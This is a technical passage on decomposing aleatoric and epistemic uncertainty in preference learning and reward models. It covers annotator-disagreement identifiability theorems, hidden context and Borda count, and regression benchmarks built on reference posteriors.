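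Researchers test the estimates of disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) by comparing each with its own true value, using either correlation or absolute error. Rank correlation measures how well a method orders the pairs. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which concerns classifiers and not reward models, reports a separate correlation for each part. Training on labels of annotator disagreement brought the aleatoric correlation to 0.785, against 0.523 without them, while the epistemic correlation stayed between 0.279 and 0.287 across versions. The paper presents this as confirmation that the two components are independent. It is fair evidence that changing one leaves the other unchanged, but a correlation of 0.28 means that the epistemic estimates track the true values only weakly, however stable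 they are.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a method whose estimates were a tenth of the true epistemic variance on every pair would get a perfect score. This wouldn't harm a developer who sends the most uncertain pairs out for more votes. But a developer who stops buying votes once the epistemic variance falls below some threshold would stop after about a tenth of the votes needed, because this variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes.

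Absolute error catches mistakes of scale but can make a method that has learned nothing look accurate. In Zhao and Jun's pool, the true variance of a vote runs only from about 0.197 to 0.25. A program that estimated 0.23 for every comparison would never be off by more than 0.034, yet it would not distinguish hard comparisons from easy ones. Absolute error is more informative when the generator has a wide range of true values. Absolute error also requires the estimate and the truth to be the same quantity. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* express epistemic uncertainty as a standard deviation of scores, which cannot be subtracted from a variance of probabilities. Unless somebody first converts the scores to probabilities, one can compare only rankings.

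A known prior allows another check, which doesn't require a correlation. If the program draws preference probabilities uniformly, the average entropy of a vote over all pairs is 0.5 nats. A correct learner's aleatoric estimates must also average 0.5 nats, however many votes it has seen. Before any votes, every estimate is 0.5. After two votes, A is equally likely to have received 0, 1 or 2 of them, and the corresponding estimates are 0.458, 0.583 and 0.458, which average 0.5. If a method's average aleatoric estimate drifts as the dataset grows, the method is counting some ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty.

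## What preference labels can reveal in principle

Two of the pools described above give response A 62 per cent of the votes. In the first, every person would sometimes choose A and sometimes B. In the second, 62 per cent of people would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. If each person votes once and the dataset leaves out names, both pools produce the same distribution of votes. The programmer who built the pools can tell them apart by looking at the settings, but a learner that receives only the votes can't, however many it gets.

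Saravanan and colleagues worked out how far this problem extends by asking which facts about annotators are *identifiable*, meaning that the distribution of the observed data determines them uniquely. They assume nothing about reward scores or the Bradley-Terry curve, so their answer applies to any method that learns from votes.

### Three quantities behind a vote

In the model, an annotator has one of three private reactions to a preference pair: +1 (prefers the first response), −1 (prefers the second) or 0 (neither). Zero covers ties, refusals, indecision and the view that the two responses can't be compared. Each annotator also has a stable type $z$, which may reflect values, taste in style or a reading of the instructions. An annotator of type $z$ has reaction 0 with probability $a(z)$, and $m(z)$ is that annotator's average reaction over many askings. Only a share $1-a(z)$ of those reactions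 is nonzero, so $|m(z)| \le 1-a(z)$.

Three quantities then describe the pool's view of the pair:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

The average direction of preference is $\mu$, which runs from −1 to 1. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the between-annotator variance from the previous section, except that votes now count as ±1 instead of 0 or 1, which makes every variance four times as large. The two types in the earlier worked example picked A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, so their values of $m$ are 0.8 and −0.6. That gives $\mu = 0.24$ and $\tau = 0.4704$, four times the earlier 0.1176. The share of reactions that are not a strict choice is $\alpha$.

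Most labeling interfaces have no button for "neither". The model assumes that an annotator with reaction 0 tosses a fair coin and clicks accordingly.

### What anonymous votes determine

Under this assumption the first response gets a share $(1+\mu)/2$ of the votes, so the votes determine $\mu$. The theorem says that they determine nothing else. For a given $\mu$, the same votes are compatible with every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ that satisfies

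$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2,$$

and with no others. If A gets 62 per cent of the votes, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.76. Even if everyone has a strict preference, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.9424, so the between-annotator part may be none of the variance or all of it.

To prove the limits, average the constraint $|m(z)| \le 1-a(z)$ over the pool, which gives $|\mu| \le 1-\alpha$. Since $m(z)$ lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so $m(z)^2 \le 1-a(z)$ as well. Averaging this gives $\mu^2+\tau \le 1-\alpha$.

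Every point within the limits corresponds to a possible pool. If all annotators are alike, with $m=\mu$ and $a=\alpha$, then $\tau$ is zero. In the most divided pool, a share $(1-\alpha+\mu)/2$ always prefers the first response, a share $(1-\alpha-\mu)/2$ always prefers the second, and the remaining $\alpha$ never has a strict preference. The average of $m^2$ is $1-\alpha$, which puts $\tau$ at its upper limit. Mixing annotators from these two pools in different proportions leaves $\mu$ and $\alpha$ unchanged and produces every value of $\tau$ in between.

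An even vote is the clearest case. The table shows three pools that each split 50–50, along with two other kinds of data discussed below.

| Pool | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Anonymous forced votes | Same person asked twice | "Neither" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical coin-flippers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | answers match half the time | 50–50, nobody abstains |
| Two firmly opposed camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | answers always match | 50–50, nobody abstains |
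| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | answers match half the time | everybody abstains |

A developer would want to average out the noise in the coin-flippers' votes, personalise the system for the two camps, and ask a better question of the people with no preference. No rule based on the votes can choose reliably among these actions. Any two of these pools produce the same distribution of data, so a rule for telling them apart gives each answer with the same probability in both. Its two error probabilities therefore add up to 1, and it is wrong at least half the time in one of the pools, however many votes it uses.

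Undecided annotators may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. If they click the first response with probability $\lambda$, the average vote becomes $\mu + (2\lambda-1)\alpha$, and the votes no longer determine even $\mu$. For example, if 62 per cent of annotators have no preference and click A out of habit, while the other 38 per cent prefer B, A wins the vote even though nobody prefers it. Showing the two responses in random order would cancel a habit of clicking the first one, but not a habit of clicking the longer one.

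### Asking twice, and allowing "neither"

Asking some annotators the same question twice identifies $\tau$. Two votes $Y$ and $Y'$, each +1 or −1, have a product of 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so they differ with probability $(1-\mathbb{E}[YY'])/2$. For two different annotators, the votes are independent and the expected product is $\mu^2$. For one annotator of type $z$ asked twice, it is $m(z)^2$, which averages $\mu^2+\tau$ over the pool. Hence

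$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the worked example, two people disagree 47.1 per cent of the time, and one person disagrees with themselves 23.6 per cent of the time. The difference is 0.235, which is half of 0.4704.

This derivation requires the second answer to be a fresh draw from the same type. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it looks more consistent than they are. If 30 per cent of the coin-flippers' second answers came from memory, their self-disagreement would fall from 50 to 35 per cent, and the formula would give a $\tau$ of 0.3 when the true value is zero. Even a correct $\tau$ does not show why annotators differ. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a stable difference may come from values or merely from different readings of the instructions.

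A "neither" button identifies $\alpha$, which is the share of people who press it, but doesn't distinguish the coin-flippers from the two camps. Repeated questions don't identify $\alpha$, because coin-flippers and people with no preference contradict themselves equally often. Identifying all three quantities therefore takes both kinds of data.

A single abstain button doesn't distinguish ties from incomparable responses, so separating them takes two buttons. If annotators also answer the same comparison twice with the button available, researchers can see whether the same people tend to abstain each time, and whether they lean towards one response when they do choose.

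### A synthetic test, and what the guarantee costs

To test the practical consequences, Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 questions in three equal groups, each calling for a different action. In the "average out" group, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.02. The "personalise" group has a $\tau$ of 0.35 and an $\alpha$ of 0.02, and the "ask again" group has the reverse. All three groups use the same 120 values of $\mu$, drawn between −0.6 and 0.6, so their anonymous votes have the same distribution.

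Each question gets 512 anonymous votes, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs (two answers from one person), and the same number of labels with abstention allowed. The decision rule chooses "ask again" if the estimate of $\alpha$ exceeds 0.15. If not, it chooses "personalise" when the estimate of $\tau$ exceeds 0.15 and "average out" when it doesn't. With anonymous votes alone, the rule always chooses "average out" and is right a third of the time. With only one of the other two kinds of data added, there is still one action the rule can never choose, so its accuracy is at most two thirds.

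The paper plots the simulated accuracies as curves. The approximate numbers below come from applying the binomial formula and a normal approximation to the same settings.

| Data used | 2 extra labels or pairs | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous votes only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Votes and repeat pairs | 41% | 51% | 61% |
| Labels with abstention | 51% | 65% | 67% |
| All three | 58% | 82% | 94% |

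Estimating $\alpha$ takes few labels because it only requires counting abstentions. Estimating $\tau$ takes many more. With 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of the estimate is still about 0.125, and the true value in the "average out" group is only 0.13 below the threshold. About one question in seven in that group is therefore misclassified as "personalise", and these mistakes account for most of the remaining errors.

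A further theorem gives numbers of labels that are enough to choose the right action on every question at once. For $Q$ questions and a failure probability of $\delta$, it requires

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{vote}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{abstain}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. Here $\Gamma$ is 0.13. With 360 questions and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the guarantee needs about 20,200 repeat pairs, 80,800 anonymous votes and 1,260 abstention labels for each question. The largest budget in the simulation was 64, 512 and 64.

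The simulation is consistent with the theorem, which sets a stricter standard. An accuracy of 94 per cent leaves about 22 of the 360 questions wrong, whereas the theorem guarantees no errors in 95 runs out of 100. The bounds are also loose, because they hold for any bounded data. By a normal approximation, roughly 1,000 repeat pairs and 2,000 votes per question would be enough to meet that standard. That is still far more than anyone collects for a single preference pair, so in practice $\tau$ has to be estimated for whole groups of questions, or with a model that shares information between them.

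Another difficulty appears when votes are few. The estimate of $\tau$ subtracts the square of the estimated $\mu$, which makes it too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of anonymous votes. With 512 votes the error is at most 0.002. With one vote per pair, the formula never gives a positive value. (A corrected version exists, but it needs at least two votes.)

A separate simulation of 250 questions tests the estimates of $\tau$ themselves. In its graph for 32 repeat pairs, each point is an average over 250 runs, and so uses 8,000 pairs. The graph can show that the estimates are nearly right on average, but an estimate from a single run of 32 pairs has a standard error of up to about 0.18, which is large when the true values range only from 0 to 0.8.

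All these tests are matched, meaning that the program builds its pools the way the proof describes. None of them involves training a reward model. The results therefore confirm the algebra and show how quickly errors shrink, but they can't show whether real annotators answer a repeated question independently or use a "neither" button as the model assumes.

### Truths that the votes do not determine

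The theorem affects how to interpret results on any synthetic benchmark. A programmer can write three generators, one for each of the 50–50 pools above, and record the true $\tau$ for each. A method that receives only anonymous votes must treat all three alike. One that attributes all disagreement to stable differences between people will get a perfect score on the two camps and the largest possible error on the coin-flippers. A method that does recover $\tau$ from such votes must be relying on an assumption that happens to hold in the generator.

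For a model that sees only the prompt and the responses, the total aleatoric uncertainty of a pair is still identifiable, given enough votes on that pair. When votes are coded as 0 and 1, the variance of a vote from a randomly drawn annotator is $(1-\mu^2)/4$, which depends only on $\mu$. The theorem concerns only what the total uncertainty consists of, which matters for a model that also receives annotators' identities and for a developer deciding whether to personalise.

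An assumption can also be reasonable and informative. The theorem allows annotators' reactions to different pairs to be related in any way, so votes on other pairs don't help. Reward models assume much more about how those reactions are related. In the previous section's example, a pool of two types split about 62–38 on both of two pairs, which no single type with a linear reward could have done. A learner that assumes linear Bradley-Terry rewards could therefore infer from anonymous votes that the pool contains more than one type.

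But this inference depends on the assumption being correct. If identical annotators all preferred the first response but each clicked the wrong button 38 per cent of the time, both pairs would still show 62 per cent, and the learner would find types that do not exist. Even the right assumption does not help if the pool consists of two equal groups with exactly opposite weights, because every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about any feature.

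Some designers of training methods avoid the problem by making weaker claims. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a fitted scale in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper does not assume that this scale recovers annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from an underspecified task or legitimate differences in preference.

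### Hidden context and unobserved types

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns when it ignores differences between annotators. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model, such as an annotator's identity, a passing mood, or the instructions that a particular group of annotators received.

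They prove that a Bradley-Terry learner with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the others. This is because, at the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number (apart from a small correction for the penalty that keeps scores finite). The predicted number rises with the response's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

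Borda count can differ sharply from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and may mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose one point of utility from the mention, while the other 20 per cent gain ten points. The mention raises average utility by 1.2 points, but users vote against it four to one. If the gain were only three points, the mention would lower average utility by 0.2 points, and the votes would be the same. Each vote records which option a person prefers, not by how much, so no algorithm given only the votes can tell the two situations apart. They prove more generally that no method that learns from comparisons alone can always rank responses by expected utility, even with unlimited data.

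A small synthetic test shows how far Borda count can diverge from expected utility. Each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Its utility is $a$ if $a$ is below 0.8. Otherwise, its utility is either $2a$ or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Expected utility is therefore always $a$, and the best response is 1. But that response has a Borda count of only 0.55, the same as the response at 0.45, while responses just under 0.8 reach almost 0.9. A standard preference model learned scores that closely followed the Borda count.

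Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a version that gives each response a distribution of scores, and it correctly found high variance from 0.8 upwards. This is compatible with the theorem of Saravanan, Salla and Kota. The method assumes that the scores of the two responses vary independently, and it draws on comparisons across many pairs. Nor does it say what kind of variance it has found, since in this test the hidden coin could represent either irrationality or an unobserved variable. (Mean-and-variance reward models inherit this ambiguity.)

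The learned ranking still matches the ranking by expected utility if hidden context adds noise to each response's value independently and with the same distribution, and the noise meets mild technical conditions. The Pell Grant example does not meet these requirements, because income strongly affects the value of one response and barely affects the others.

Later work looks for better ways to combine preference labels or for more information about the annotators. *The Sign Estimator* argues that the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way to combine feedback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that a single system serves different types of user best by following their average reward, which requires additional information about annotators. Even a little of this information helps, but learning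 the best system consistently requires full feedback from every type of user.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that binary comparisons are not enough to identify unobserved types, but that comparisons of three responses can be. For example, half of one pool might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second pool all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both pools. But if each person picks a favourite among the three, B gets no votes in the first pool and a third of them in the second.

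Researchers can test whether annotators fall into stable types by asking each annotator the same question more than once. Ranking three responses does not replace this repetition, because identical annotators who each choose at random between the orders A, B, C and C, B, A would give the same mix of rankings as a pool in which half always choose the first order and half always choose the second. If stable types are assumed to exist, three-way rankings help to describe them.

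### Conflict within one person

The discussion so far has assumed that each annotator has a single average reaction to a pair. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider a person who holds several priorities and has no fixed way to trade them off. In their trolley problem example, a runaway trolley can spare only one of two groups. If one group contains a thousand strangers and the other contains the person's mother, saving more people conflicts with protecting family. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, no priority applies. Flanigan and Si call these states *conflict* and *indifference*, and a forced choice does not record either one. They also prove that Bradley-Terry and similar score-based models amount to a special case of their own model, one in which any indecision is just noise between two decisive answers.

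How a person resolves a conflict between priorities determines what their labels look like. Flanigan and Si simulate people who answer at random, people with a bias, and people who always let one priority override the rest. The person who answers at random behaves like the undecided annotator with a fair coin described above. The person with a bias behaves like one with an unfair coin, which shifts the apparent $\mu$. The person who always applies the same overriding priority gives the same answer every time. If that priority differs from person to person, repeated questions will show persistent disagreement, even though each person feels torn. In the simulations, a learner that assumed the wrong way of resolving conflict did much worse on some measures and modestly worse on others.

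Letting people report indecision avoids these losses. In the same simulations, it also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences accurately, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. One reason is that an "undecided" reply shows that the options are close to balanced, which a forced vote does not. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties decades ago, and *TODO* uses such an extension to train language models. But ties describe conflict poorly. A person torn between their mother and a thousand strangers does not regard the two outcomes as equally good, and a developer who treats the answer as a tie will conclude that either outcome is acceptable.

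Pairwise questions cannot reveal some priorities. A person may want an automated rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, and whether a decision satisfies that wish depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si show that a learner cannot detect the strongest priorities of this kind from answers about individual cases, even if it allows for the possibility that they exist. Repeating the question would not help, because the missing information is about the other cases. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state such priorities directly, in text or through structured questions, and then using those statements to interpret their choices.

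## Tests against a known reference posterior, and the dispute over what the truth is

Even when a reference posterior is available, researchers disagree about which quantity is the true epistemic uncertainty. A method can score well under one definition and badly under another.

### One pair, three answers

The pair from the earlier example received nine votes for response A out of 18. Under a uniform prior, its reference posterior is Beta(10,10), with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.012. Suppose a reward model trained on those votes predicts 0.6, perhaps because someone stopped its training too early. Suppose also that the test uses squared loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and a vote coded as 0 or 1.

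*Posterior spread* is the variance of the reference posterior. Here it is 0.012, regardless of what the reward model predicts. A method can only compute the spread of its own posterior, such as the variance across an ensemble. The two values are guaranteed to match only if the method uses the generator's prior and noise model and performs exact inference.

*Excess risk* is the extra expected loss from predicting 0.6 instead of $p^*$, the single true value that the generator drew. Under squared loss, it is $(0.6-p^*)^2$, which is 0 if $p^*$ is 0.6 and 0.04 if $p^*$ is 0.4.

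Wizgall and colleagues average this extra loss over the reference posterior. They call the total expected loss the *posterior risk* and its epistemic part the *posterior excess risk*, which for this pair is $0.012 + 0.1^2 = 0.022$.

| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | If the truth is 0.6 | If the truth is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior spread | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Excess risk against the fixed truth | 0 | 0.04 |
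| Posterior excess risk | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Wizgall and colleagues object to posterior spread because it ignores the model's mistakes, so a badly trained model can be wrong and still have low uncertainty. They object to excess risk because it rewards luck. A model that is given no votes and outputs 0.6 gets a perfect score whenever the truth is 0.6, even though it had no data to support that answer.

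The last two definitions, excess risk and posterior excess risk, have the same average over many runs of the generator. This is because drawing a truth and then votes produces each combination as often as drawing votes and then a truth from the reference posterior. The choice between them does affect how a benchmark ranks individual pairs, which is what most benchmarks score.

### Splitting posterior risk

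Write $a$ for the model's prediction, $p$ for a truth drawn from the reference posterior and $m$ for the mean of that posterior. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{Bayes error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(m-a)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}.$$

The *Bayes error*, the loss that would remain if the truth were known, is the aleatoric part. The other two terms make up the epistemic part. They come from writing $p-a$ as $(p-m)+(m-a)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $m$ is the mean of $p$. For the pair above, the three terms are 0.238, 0.012 and 0.010, which add up to 0.260. A direct calculation gives the same total, since a vote is equally likely to be 1 or 0 and the expected loss is therefore $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2$.

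Wizgall and colleagues prove that the same three-part split holds for other common losses. With log-loss, the Bayes error becomes the expected entropy, and the spread becomes the mutual information between the vote and the truth. The deployment gap becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $m$ to $a$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For this pair, the three terms are 0.669, 0.024 and 0.020 nats. The entropy decomposition from the first section is the special case in which the model predicts the posterior mean and the gap is zero.

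The deployment gap does not quite fit the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce, because in this example finishing the training on the same 18 votes would close it. A developer therefore mainly needs the spread to decide whether to buy more votes, but needs the spread plus the gap to decide whether to trust the current prediction. The bias of the AI teacher in Frankel and colleagues' generator would also appear in this gap if the learner treated the teacher's labels as correct.

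The true aleatoric value also depends on the prior. Wizgall and colleagues point out that if the prior allows only labels that are certain once the truth is known, aleatoric uncertainty is zero for every sample. For preferences, this would mean a generator in which all annotators agree on every pair and never make mistakes. A learner with few votes might still predict 0.5, but all of that uncertainty would be epistemic.

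### A benchmark built on reference posteriors

Wizgall and colleagues applied these definitions in a large benchmark of regression tasks, in which a method predicts a continuous number. The benchmark contains no preference pairs, votes or reward models.

They started from 13 public tables on subjects such as wine chemistry, concrete strength and bicycle hire, with between 908 and 53,940 rows each. They kept the input columns and replaced the targets with synthetic ones. To create a task, a program draws a true function from one of three priors:

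- a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values, with settings chosen for each table
- a sum of 200 decision trees, which gives functions with abrupt jumps
- a small neural network with random weights, which gives smooth functions

The program then adds normal noise whose variance is constant, rises steadily in one direction, peaks in two separate regions, or jumps at a boundary. The training rows either cover the whole range of inputs or leave out the fifth of the rows farthest from the centre. The combinations give 312 conditions, each repeated ten times, for a total of 3,120 tasks.

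For each task, the program conditions the same prior on the training sample and stores 1,000 draws from the reference posterior. The posterior is exact for the Gaussian process but approximate for the other two priors, so sampling errors could make the reference inaccurate. Wizgall and colleagues checked this and found that the true function fell inside the posterior's central 90 per cent interval about 90 per cent of the time under all three priors. The typical sampling error in the posterior variance was 4 to 6 per cent, which is small enough for ranking inputs.

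They tested 17 methods, including Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each method on how well its total uncertainty fitted held-out targets, so the tuning did not reward any particular way of dividing that uncertainty. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its estimates and the true values across test inputs.

Correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the noise level. SNGP-Het puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network and limits how much each layer can stretch distances between inputs. Deep ensembles, the neural-network version of the ensembles described earlier, ranked in the middle on epistemic uncertainty.

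Every method's epistemic estimates matched posterior spread better than posterior excess risk, which suggests that the methods miss much of the deployment gap. All the estimates were a poor match for excess risk against the fixed truth. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because that excess risk depends on where the truth lies, which no estimate based on the sample can predict.

The limit on stretching is relevant to reward models because they also compute their scores from a network's internal features. Without the limit, a network can map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as a training example, and any uncertainty estimate based on those features will then be too low. Adding the limit to four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features raised the correlation between their estimates and posterior excess risk by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to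 ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between networks.

Changing the prior changed the rankings only moderately. Wizgall and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. Across the three priors it was 0.81 for epistemic estimates and 0.93 for aleatoric ones. The top three methods on epistemic uncertainty (the two named above and an ordinary Gaussian process) and the bottom two were the same under each prior. But methods did better when the prior resembled them, especially tree methods, whose average rank was 9.0 when the truth was a sum of trees and 12.8 otherwise. Gaussian processes and neural networks each gained less than one rank from a matching prior. A benchmark with only tree-like truths would have made tree methods look considerably better than they are on other kinds of truth.

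The results carry over to preferences only in part. In these regression tasks, the noise level and the unknown function are separate, so the correct aleatoric value at an input does not depend on the training sample. For a vote, the preference probability $p$ determines both the prediction and the noise $p(1-p)$, so a learner that is ignorant about $p$ is ignorant about both, and the correct aleatoric value changes as votes arrive. Wizgall and colleagues derive the formulas for class labels, which would cover votes, but leave experiments on them to future work.

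### How much correlation is too much

In a 2024 benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether methods separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, in part by measuring the correlation between the two estimates. High correlations in that and other work led some researchers to doubt that the estimates measured different things. Those benchmarks had no true values for comparison, so nobody could say how high the correlation should be.

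In the newer benchmark, which Bálint Mucsányi also co-authored, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true posterior spread have an average rank correlation of 0.42. Some correlation is natural, since noise also makes each observation less informative. Wizgall and colleagues subtract this true correlation from the correlation each method produces and call the difference *excess entanglement*.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, if spread is the truth | Excess, if posterior excess risk is the truth |
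|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential neural network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

For the first three methods, subtracting the true correlation removes most of the correlation that had worried researchers if the truth is defined as spread, and less of it if the truth is defined as posterior excess risk. The deep ensemble has less excess correlation than VLGP under either definition, yet VLGP's estimates track the true values better. A low correlation between the two estimates is therefore poor evidence that either is accurate. Researchers have also reported correlated estimates on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset discussed in the next section, but its true correlation is unknown and so can't be subtracted.

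The evidential methods have a more basic problem. They train one model to output the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. For a total variance $T$ and a further output $\nu$, the split is

$$\text{aleatoric} = T\,\frac{\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = T\,\frac{1}{1+\nu}.$$

The predictive distribution can be the same for any positive $\nu$, so the fit to the data does not determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A penalty added during training does affect the split. It lowers $\nu$ most where prediction errors are large, including where the data are merely noisy. A smaller $\nu$ raises the epistemic share, so noise is counted as ignorance. In the boosted-tree version, the effect of $\nu$ varied so little that the two estimates ranked the inputs identically.

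### Indirect tests against direct ones

Wizgall and colleagues also ran the usual kind of indirect test to see whether it would rank the methods the same way. They trained the methods on white wines, then used the epistemic estimates to tell red wines from held-out white wines. The score is the chance that a random red wine has a higher estimate than a random held-out white one, so guessing gives 0.5.

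With all the wines, the ranking closely matched the direct one. Kendall's $W$ was 0.89, where 0.5 means no association between two rankings. But the red wines differ so much chemically from the whites that a method could succeed by measuring only distance from the training data, which scored 0.98 on its own.

Wizgall and colleagues then matched the red and white wines by distance, which left about 134 of each. Agreement fell to 0.64 for posterior excess risk and 0.49 for spread. Deep ensembles now came first at 0.67, followed by SNGP-Het at 0.55 and VLGP at 0.53. They conclude that such tasks cannot directly measure the quality of epistemic estimates, because the choice of task determines which methods do well.

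The matched wines also showed a real error in the benchmark's two best methods, VLGP and SNGP-Het. When the truth came from a Gaussian process, the true spread was 1.36 times as high on the matched red wines as on the matched whites. The deep ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as high on the reds, VLGP's was only 1.05 times as high, and SNGP-Het's was lower. VLGP and SNGP-Het had tracked the variation among white wines much better than the ensemble did, so their average scores were high even though they failed on unfamiliar combinations of ordinary measurements. One pair of wine datasets can't show how common this failure is, but a preference generator could test for it directly, using pairs whose features are individually familiar but have not appeared together before.

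### What standard estimates leave out

*Position* argues more broadly that the standard epistemic estimates omit part of what they are meant to measure. Its main example is a regression problem with one input. The true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left side of the input range, and is simple with large noise on the right. On the left, a deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true.

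This happens because each network learns the noise level from its own errors. If the true mean is $f$, the predicted mean is $\hat f$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $\sigma^2 + (f-\hat f)^2$, and the network's noise estimate includes both terms. If every network in the ensemble smooths the curve in the same way, their predictions also agree, and the epistemic estimate stays low.

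With preference data, bias can make the aleatoric estimate too high or too low, because a Bradley-Terry model computes it from the predicted probability. If the true probability is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.7, its aleatoric variance is 0.21 when it should be 0.09. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.9, the variance is 0.09 when it should be 0.21. The argument that bias contaminates the split therefore applies to reward models, but not the claim that bias always inflates the aleatoric part.

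The second half of the argument in *Position* concerns variance. A trained network depends on which data were sampled (*data uncertainty*) and on randomness in training, such as its random starting point (*procedural uncertainty*). All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. The experiment measured both kinds by training ten networks on each of 20 datasets drawn from the generator. The deep ensemble's estimate missed the variation between datasets. Ensembles that train each member on a resampled version of the one dataset should capture some of this variation, but they also underestimated it.

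This experiment introduces a fourth answer key, which holds the truth fixed and measures how much predictions would vary if the data were collected again. Suppose a learner predicts the vote share and the true probability is 0.6. Over repeated samples of 18 votes, its prediction has a variance of $0.24/18$, or 0.013, whether the sample in hand contains nine votes for A or 17. Wizgall and colleagues object that averaging over samples ignores gaps in the particular sample the learner received. The variance is therefore a poor guide to where more votes are needed, but a reasonable way to assess a training procedure. It also requires no prior, only a generator that can be rerun, so it would work with designs like the ranking generator of Pokharel and colleagues.

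The two sets of results are compatible because the regression benchmark uses rank correlation, which ignores the size of the estimates, whereas *Position* is mainly about their size. *Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately.

*Position* also argues that two categories are too few. It divides epistemic uncertainty into five sources, which call for different remedies:

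- *Approximation error* arises when no setting of the model fits the truth, as with a single linear reward for a pool with two types of annotator. More votes leave it in place, and the remedy is a richer model.
- *Estimation bias* comes from limited data and from training penalties that pull the model away from its best setting.
- Data uncertainty shrinks as votes accumulate.
- Procedural uncertainty shrinks if a developer averages many training runs, without any new votes.
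- *Distributional uncertainty* arises when test pairs differ from the training pairs.

The three-part split of posterior risk partly does this, since the deployment gap includes both approximation error and estimation bias. It does not separate the two, so a developer who measured a large gap would still have to find out whether to change the model or the training.

Some methods try to include bias by training a second network to predict the first one's errors. *Position* accepts that this approach handles bias, though it requires maintaining an additional model. But DEUP, the version in the regression benchmark, was among the two worst methods at estimating epistemic uncertainty. Turning a predicted error into an epistemic estimate requires subtracting the noise at that input. With only one observation per input, DEUP subtracted the same average noise level everywhere, which leaves any variation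 in noise in the epistemic estimate. A preference dataset with one vote per pair would cause the same problem.

### Using the answer key for training

Researchers can also use a generator to train a model to separate disagreement from ignorance. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) does this with *prior-fitted networks*, which train on many small synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset, such a network outputs a predictive distribution for any input in a single pass, without further training.

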